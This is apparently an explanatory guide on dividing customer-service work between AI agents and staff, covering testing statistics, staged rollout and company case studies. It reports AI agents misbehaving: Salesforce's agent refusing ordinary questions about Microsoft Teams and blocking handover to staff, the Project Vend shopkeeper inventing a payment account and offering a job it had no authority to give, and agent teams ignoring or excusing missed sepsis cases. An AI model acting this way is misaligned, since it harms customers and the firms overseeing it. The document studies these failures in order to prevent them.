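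This was a single agent, and better wiring would have helped a lot. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that the grader was weakest on failures that span several messages, such as forgetting which order the customer had agreed to. At the refund desk, a grader that sees one reply at a time could approve a polite request for a photograph that the customer had already sent.

### How many cases are enough?

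If an agent completes 300 independent runs without a failure, the retailer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. This is the same calculation that called for 3,000 clean cases to support a rate below one in 1,000, and a quick version of it divides 3 by the number of clean runs. A few failures change the result considerably:

| Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate after 300 runs | Runs needed to support a rate below 1% |
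|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | About 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | About 475 |
| 3 | 2.6% | About 775 |

The retailer must set the number of runs before it starts testing, because the calculation doesn't hold if it keeps testing until it gets 300 runs in a row without a failure.

The runs must also be independent and resemble the cases the agent will meet. Running 30 claims ten times each gives 300 runs but only 30 different claims. Those runs can show how consistently the agent handles the 30 claims, which is what pass^k measures, but they are weak evidence of how it will handle the rest of a month's claims.

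For the same reason, the pass rate on a suite of past failures isn't an estimate of the agent's live error rate. The suite contains mostly unusual and difficult cases, so an agent that passes 80 per cent of it might be right about 97 per cent of ordinary claims. The retailer needs the random audits to estimate the live rate. If the agent got 12 of 400 audited claims wrong, its true error rate is probably between about 1.6 and 5.2 per cent.

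### Known failures and held-back cases

A team can get an agent to pass the tests for every known failure without making it much better. If the suite contains a customer's false claim about a blue lamp, telling the agent to distrust claims about blue lamps will get it through the test, but it will also distrust honest customers who make them. This is overfitting, in which a system improves on the cases used to adjust it but not on new ones.

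Hiding some failures from the developers helps to detect repairs that fit only individual cases. Out of 120 collected failures, the retailer might give its developers 80 and hide the other 40. If the new version passes all 80 but only 24 of the hidden ones, many of the repairs are of this kind. Near-copies have to stay in the same group, because splitting ten claims from the same fraudster between the two groups would make the hidden cases too easy. Once the developers have studied a hidden failure, it belongs in the ordinary suite, and a new failure should replace it.

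Practitioners disagree about how early to write tests. Anthropic recommends writing some before an agent can pass them, to define what it should learn to do. It also says that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are a good start. *AI Evals* generally advises against writing tests before seeing failures, because nobody can predict how a language model will go wrong, but allows an exception where the team knows exactly what success looks like. The refund desk can use that exception to test its hard triggers, such as an injury, before an agent has missed one.

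Anthropic and *AI Evals* also differ over tests that always pass. Anthropic expects a regression suite to pass almost every time, since a drop would show that something that used to work has broken. *AI Evals* advises running such tests less often or retiring them, especially if they need an expensive model grader. The retailer should run the payment test after every change because it costs almost nothing, but it could run a costly check of tone every few weeks.

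Large test suites can be slow. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent at Meta whose main test had 519 questions and took about three hours. Using records of 574 runs, it found that 200 well-chosen questions could estimate the full score to within about one percentage point on average. Meta adopted a simpler but slightly less accurate method, a fixed set of questions spread across difficulty levels. A subset is good enough for tracking an average, but critical tests should run every time because a subset could leave out the one test that would catch a double payment.

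### Do test results predict live results?

A change that improves test scores may not improve the service, though Gupta and colleagues report a strong correlation between scores in simulated conversations and live results at Nubank. In a live comparison, their new card-delivery agent raised the share of requests resolved without a person by 29 percentage points over earlier versions, and a customer-recommendation score by 37 points. They were evaluating their own company's agents, and a high recommendation score doesn't prove that the decisions were right, since a customer who obtained a refund by fraud might also give a high score.

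Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that besides a grader that agrees with people, a firm needs evidence from past changes that improvements on the test led to improvements in live use. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, tried this on 183 changes to news headlines. A model's ratings of how informative the headlines were explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in how the changes affected clicks. Because an informative headline need not attract clicks, this weak result mainly shows the danger of testing for something other than the outcome the firm wants. For product strategies, *A/B Agent* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's overall scores and live results, which corresponds to about 45 per cent of the variation.

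A biased grader can reverse the result. In Schultzberg's example, a new version is better by 2 percentage points, but the grader is 3 points less likely to recognise its good answers, so it scores a quarter of a point lower. Adding more test cases makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the bias.

People also change their behaviour when a system changes. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that a model that beats another on a fixed set of requests can do worse than it in live use, because each model leads users to ask different things. If the refund desk's new agent accepts blurred photographs, customers will soon send more of them.

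Live trials are necessary for important changes. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends using tests to choose which changes go to a live trial, and reports that only about 12 per cent of the company's live experiments lead to the release of a successful change. If a firm starts releasing some changes on test results alone, Schultzberg advises it to put a random share of them through a live trial anyway. Otherwise the firm can't tell whether its tests still predict live results.

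### Rules for moving a step

A step should change hands according to rules that a manager wrote before the trial began, because a team that wants the savings will be tempted to lower the standard afterwards. The rules apply only to steps that the law or another good reason does not already reserve for people. For damage claims, the refund desk could use these invented limits:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Record required to move on |
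|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Decide every claim, although only the clerks' decisions take effect | 1,000 claims with an error rate inside the agreed limit, and a pass on every hard-trigger test |
| Limited release | Settle one claim in twenty, up to $50, with payments held for a day while a clerk checks them | 300 claims with no serious mistake |
| Wider release | Settle half of the claims up to $150, with one in ten audited | Three months of audits inside the limit |
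| Normal use | Settle claims up to $300 unless another trigger applies, with one in twenty audited | The audits continue |

In shadow mode, the agent works on real cases but its decisions have no effect. The clerks should not see its answers, or they may copy them and make the agent look more accurate than it is. Shadow mode is a good test of how the agent judges a finished file but a poor test of conversation, because the customer answers the clerk's questions, not the agent's. It would not have revealed the double payment either, since the agent makes no payments in this mode.

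A limited release covers those gaps while keeping the damage small. Pan and colleagues found that firms often released agents to their own staff first for the same reason. The support agent in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* went through offline tests, a live comparison with another version, and then a human review of real conversations. The target was critical errors in fewer than 5 per cent of reviewed segments. That target is too lenient for serious mistakes at the refund desk.

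Even a trial of 300 claims with no serious mistakes supports only the conclusion that the rate of such mistakes is below 1 per cent, which could still mean about 80 a month among 8,000 requests. No affordable trial can show that an agent will almost never pay a claim twice or overlook an injury. The retailer has to prevent those failures with code and hard triggers for handover, and use the trial to measure ordinary misjudgements.

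**Withdrawal.** After one double payment or missed injury, the retailer should suspend the action concerned until it has found the cause. For ordinary mistakes, the desk could narrow the agent's authority if a monthly audit of 400 claims finds 20 or more mistakes. If the true error rate is still 3 per cent, this will happen by chance in about 2 per cent of months. If the rate has doubled to 6 per cent, a single audit will detect the change about four times in five.

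The retailer may be unable to move all the agent's work to clerks. At 10 minutes each, 8,000 requests a month would take about 1,333 hours, and the desk's three clerks have 390. The retailer should be able to withdraw one category from the agent at a time, such as glassware, and to switch back to the agent's previous version. If it can do neither, customers will have to wait for a clerk.

**Retesting.** When the retailer changes models, it should return to shadow mode, even if the new model scores better on public tests. It should run the whole suite and the held-back cases, reset the escalation threshold and measure how many claims the new model escalates. *AI Evals* also recommends reading a fresh set of about 100 records after a major change, because old tests cover the old model's failures. If the supplier offers a fixed, dated version of the model, the retailer should use it so that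 the model doesn't change untested.

**Turning a routine into code.** If the agent handles a category the same way every time and the audits find no mistakes, software may be able to take over. Suppose the agent has accepted all of the last 500 claims under $20 in which the courier had already reported the parcel as damaged. The retailer can write that as a rule, test it on old claims and run it in shadow mode beside the agent. Malik's system at Azure moves a routine into code only after repeated success and a human review of the logic.

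Often only part of a routine needs to change hands. Gupta and colleagues combined two lookups that an agent always had to make, in the courier's tracking and the bank's order system, into a single tool. The model could then no longer call them in the wrong order or lose one of the results. The refund desk could do the same and leave the agent to judge the damage. It should still audit the new rule, because the courier might start reporting every late parcel as damaged. The claims would then no longer fit the pattern that justified the rule and should go back to the agent or a clerk.

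## Where has the division of work broken down?

Several well-known firms have given work to an AI system and later had to change the arrangement. Weak models caused some of the trouble, and much of the rest came from what the firm asked the system to do, how it measured success, or how soon it cut staff.

### One rule in two versions

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved travellers. According to its chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to a web page stating that the airline would not consider requests after the journey. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading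 words", but the airline did not pay the difference.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot on its website told customers. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on the site and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of it against another.

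Air Canada did not explain to the tribunal how the chatbot worked. Moffatt made the first booking weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been a conventional program that repeated a stored answer. If so, every customer who asked the same question would have received the same wrong answer, and a better language model would not have helped. Either way, the airline published two conflicting versions of the same rule.

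Airline staff then failed to correct the mistake. The employee who had Moffatt's screenshot promised only to note the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. The refund desk could avoid the original fault by using code to insert the same stored text about the 30-day limit into the web page and every reply. The clerk who handles a complaint would also need the authority to honour a promise the system wrongly made.

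### A handover rate that looked too good

Salesforce put its own product, Agentforce, on its customer help site in October 2024. Bernard Slowey, who led the release, told VentureBeat that the agent began with about 10 per cent of the site's traffic and had 126 conversations in its first week, few enough for his team to read them all.

Salesforce's team celebrated when its AI agent was handing only 1 per cent of conversations to staff. Then they read some of the conversations and found frustrated customers asking for a person while the agent kept trying to help. Salesforce made it easier to reach staff, the handover rate rose to about 5 per cent, and the company says satisfaction improved. Late handovers did similar harm at Alibaba. California's AB 1609 will soon require large companies to offer a person on request.

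A low handover rate can mean that the agent solves most problems or that customers cannot get through to a person. The number of problems "resolved" can also mislead. By mid-2025, Salesforce's agent was resolving 84 per cent of queries, but the number of support cases had fallen by only 5 per cent. Both figures can be right, because many people who chat with an agent would otherwise have searched the help pages and never contacted staff. A retailer that multiplied its resolved conversations by $6, the cost of having a clerk handle one, would overstate its savings because some of those conversations would never have reached a clerk.

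The rate has since changed, and outsiders can't tell why. Engage Evolution's *Salesforce Flips the Support Script* (2026), a marketing blog post, quotes a company figure from April 2026 of 63 per cent across 2.6 million conversations, with satisfaction about the same as for human staff. The agent may have been getting harder questions, or Salesforce may have changed its definition of a resolution. The refund desk's random audits would show whether its own agent was getting worse, provided that the desk also counted customers who came back through another channel.

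### Rules in the wrong place

Salesforce told its agent not to discuss competitors and listed them by name, including Microsoft. When customers asked how to connect Microsoft Teams to Salesforce, an ordinary technical question, the agent refused to answer. The company replaced the list with a general instruction to act in Salesforce's best interest.

The other problem arose at a home security company that used Agentforce. *Salesforce disputes reports it cut 4,000 roles over AI* (Bacudo, 2026) describes an account in which the agent sometimes failed to send a satisfaction survey, although its instructions required one after every conversation. Salesforce and the customer had software send the survey automatically instead.

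Ordinary software should always have sent the survey when a conversation ended, because that step needs no judgement. A list of forbidden names was too crude for screening questions about Microsoft, because someone or something has to judge whether each question is a harmless request for help.

Salesforce and its critics disagree about what the second change meant. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quoted Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive, as saying "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago". She cited the models' randomness and failure to follow instructions. In February 2026, a company spokesperson told Bacudo that Salesforce's confidence had increased and that fixed triggers were a deliberate and standard design choice. The statements conflict on confidence, but both are consistent with switching to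 code for steps that must happen every time.

Salesforce's account of its staffing also changed. In September 2025, *AI Agents Slash 4,000 Salesforce Jobs* (McCann, 2025) reported that the company's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed fewer people. The company later denied laying off 4,000 employees, saying it had moved some to other departments, such as sales, and had not replaced others who left. Support may therefore have lost about 4,000 posts without that many people losing their jobs.

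Salesforce has kept expanding its use of agents. By May 2026, Agentforce had handled 4 million customer inquiries, twice as many as human staff had, according to *Salesforce's AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams* (Fisher, 2026). The following month, Salesforce agreed to buy Fin, the customer-service agent company formerly called Intercom, for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026).

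### Staff cuts before anyone counted the exceptions

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to answer calls. The bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. But the Finance Sector Union said in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank withdrew the cuts.

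HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* reports that the bank admitted its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and apologised to the workers. That statement does not confirm the union's figures. Both sides could be right about the calls, since the bot could have answered 2,000 a week while total demand grew by more than that.

Saving 2,000 calls a week seems too little to justify cutting 45 jobs. If each worker spent 30 hours a week on calls, the group had 1,350 hours, enough for 2,000 calls of about 40 minutes each. If calls averaged ten minutes, the bot would have saved the work of about 11 people. Unless the bank expected other savings, it could have noticed this before announcing the cuts.

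The Swedish payments company Klarna is the most cited example of a reversal, though its AI kept most of the work. In February 2024, Klarna announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million customer-service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. The company said this equalled the work of 700 full-time staff and expected the assistant to improve profit by $40 million that year. That works out to about 3,300 chats a month for each of the 700, so many of the chats were probably very short.

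In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation" factor, as quoted in EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* adds that he linked the focus on cost to "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna has not put a figure on the loss of quality, so it is hard to say how much the mistake cost.

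The reversal was narrower than many headlines suggested when they presented the recruitment as proof that the AI had failed. Klarna had neglected the customers who needed or wanted a person, and it invested in staff for them while keeping the AI for everyone else. The assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, according to CX Dive. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna hoped the new recruits would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced agents. In OODAloop's *Klarna CEO*, Siemiatkowski says the company was giving AI more customer-service work. In November 2026, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a personal assistant that shops and makes bookings for customers.

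A similar problem arose at the carmaker Ford, which relied on automated systems for quality checks that experienced engineers used to do. In June 2026 Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI tools fell short (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*). Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had mistakenly thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product (quoted in Illingworth, 2026, *The Work AI Handed Back*).

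A design requirement describes what a part should be like, but an experienced engineer may also know how parts tend to fail. If nobody has written that knowledge down, it is lost when the engineer is taken out of the process. In the same week as Poon's remarks, Ford came first among mainstream brands in an annual survey of new-car quality. It isn't possible to tell from the ranking how much the engineers contributed, and Ford also credits AI with part of the improvement.

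### An agent in charge of a shop

Project Vend gives a more detailed record than the company cases because Anthropic set it up as an experiment and published the failures. In early 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose what to sell, set prices and dealt with customers, while people bought the stock and filled the shelves.

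The shop lost money. The agent priced metal cubes without researching what they cost and sold them at a loss. It passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. Customers talked it into discounts and free items, and it told some of them to pay into an account that did not exist. When somebody pointed out that nearly all its customers were entitled to its 25 per cent staff discount, it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed within days.

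Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss became rare in a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. The agent could now see what each item had cost, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic says these required procedures were one of the most effective changes.

Adding a second agent as "chief executive" worked much less well. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive approved roughly eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused. It tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave away the whole price of an item. Anthropic thinks the chief executive was ineffective partly because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had the same blind spots. A third agent, which designed and sold custom clothing, did better, probably because its role was clearly separate.

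Customers could still trick the agents. One customer proposed a contract that fixed a price for onions in January, and both the shopkeeper and its supervisor were ready to agree until another employee told them that American law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire. At the end of 2025, the shop still needed a lot of human help.

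Code could prevent some of these losses without a better model. It can refuse any price below cost, limit the total value of discounts, and supply the only account number that customers see. It is harder to write a rule that recognises when a friendly proposal is an illegal contract. But a shop selling snacks should rarely need contracts, so a fixed rule could send every contract to a person.

### When each agent leaves the problem to another

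A firm can also divide work among several agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether this makes the result less safe, using five Claude models. They compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model. One copy acted as manager, divided the job into eight parts and gave one part to each of the other eight copies, which acted as programmers and could not message one another.

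In the main task, the agents built software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 artificial patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the result on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treatment cost $4,000 a patient and discharge cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

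No software could meet both goals, because catching 27 of the 28 cases means treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 even with no unnecessary treatments. The agents had to choose which goal to give up, and the team's software missed more sepsis cases than the single agent's. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Each figure comes from about 30 runs of each arrangement.

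The researchers attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. A programmer responsible for one component often did not run the complete system on real data. When agents did see that the system was missing patients, they were less likely to fix the problem than an agent working alone. Some said that another agent should act, others argued that the harm needed no repair, and others ignored it.

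The researchers had another model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the whole system, found harm and tried to fix it. Across all five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. Among runs that matched on these three behaviours, the estimated gap was 4 points. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so the results are weaker evidence about the cause of the gap than about its size.

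They then tried different ways of organising the team. A second task, building a news recommendation system, had a similar conflict between avoiding misinformation and attracting readers. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the original team's safety score, averaged across the five models. For the first task, the score is the share of sepsis cases caught; for the second, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

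| Arrangement | Sepsis, points gained | News, points gained |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat for the whole team | 12.5 (could be chance) | 4.3 |
| One programmer made safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (could be chance) |
| Manager writes a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead, who was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it, with a document setting out what the finished system had to achieve. Even this did not fully close the gap in the news task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, group chat recovered most of the loss for Mythos Preview but did not help Opus 4.6.

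Ten further tasks, in which agents wrote consulting proposals, partly supported this finding. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than a single agent's, but they scored higher when the team had an independent ethics lead. The gaps were smaller for most of the other models.

The explanation is also less certain outside the sepsis task. In the news task, the three behaviours accounted for only about a sixth of the gap. All the models came from Anthropic, which employs two of the researchers, and both software tasks forced a choice between conflicting goals. A refund desk would create such a conflict if it told its agents to pay every honest claim and also to keep refunds below a fixed total. If separate agents read the photographs, judge the claim and write the reply, each could follow its instructions and an honest customer could still go unpaid. The retailer should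 make one agent or person responsible for checking complete cases, with the power to stop a payment or reopen a refusal.

### Bad division or a weak model?

A firm that blames the model may wait for a better one and then repeat the mistake. A newer model would help more in some of these cases than in others.

| Case | Fault in the division of work | Fault in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Two versions of a fixed rule | Unknown, and perhaps no language model was involved |
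| Salesforce's 1 per cent handover rate | Success measured by how few customers reached staff | The agent did not recognise when to stop |
| Missed surveys | A fixed step given to an agent | It ignored a clear instruction |
| Commonwealth Bank | Jobs cut before the bank had checked the remaining work | None reported |
| Klarna | Cost given too much weight against quality | Possible, since the assistant dates from early 2024 |
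| Ford | Expert knowledge missing from the system's inputs | The tools performed below expectations |
| Project Vend | No firm limits on prices and discounts | Invented facts and gave in to pressure |
| Teams of agents | Nobody responsible for the whole system | Agents kept to their own parts despite visible harm |

Newer models would probably remove some of the faults in the last column. Sonnet 3.7 is far behind the models of late 2026, and the leading models tested with explicit escalation policies followed those policies almost perfectly. But Project Vend changed its model, tools and procedures during the same period, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to its improvement.

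The team experiment suggests that not every fault will disappear as models improve. Of the five models, Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the news task. A firm could not have predicted either result from the model's general ability or from its behaviour when working alone.

### What gets reported

The published record overrepresents both failures and successes. The press covers a famous company's reversal but not a voice bot that answers calls for years without trouble. Companies publicize their own successes with help from suppliers, but have little reason to report mediocre results.

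Many of the successes are real but hard to interpret. Klarna reported that response times had improved by 82 per cent since its assistant's launch and repeat issues had fallen by 25 per cent. According to Illingworth, an agent in IBM's personnel department answers 94 per cent of queries, and the company is tripling its graduate hiring. Smarsh (2026), a Salesforce customer, announced a 72 per cent "deflection rate" for its support agent. Deflection usually means that a customer did not go on to contact staff, so this figure has the same weakness as Salesforce's low handover rate.

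Live comparisons, such as those at Nubank and Alibaba, are more useful. They showed gains, though at Alibaba ratings were lower in the chats suited to the agent. Both companies are large and could afford to build and test their own systems, so a smaller retailer might do worse.

Surveys of job cuts do not give a reliable failure rate either. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. Bussewitz says it is hard to know how common such reversals are.

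A February 2026 survey by Careerminds covered 600 HR staff involved in layoffs during the previous year. Only 8.4 per cent said that an AI-driven reorganisation had fully met expectations and that they would do it the same way again, while 54.6 per cent found the AI needed more human supervision than planned. Among companies that had made AI-related cuts, 35.6 per cent had already restored more than half of the jobs. Careerminds sells services to people changing jobs and their employers, so it has an interest in the subject. The survey also left out firms that introduced AI without layoffs, which may include many of the firms that kept enough people to handle the cases their agents could not.
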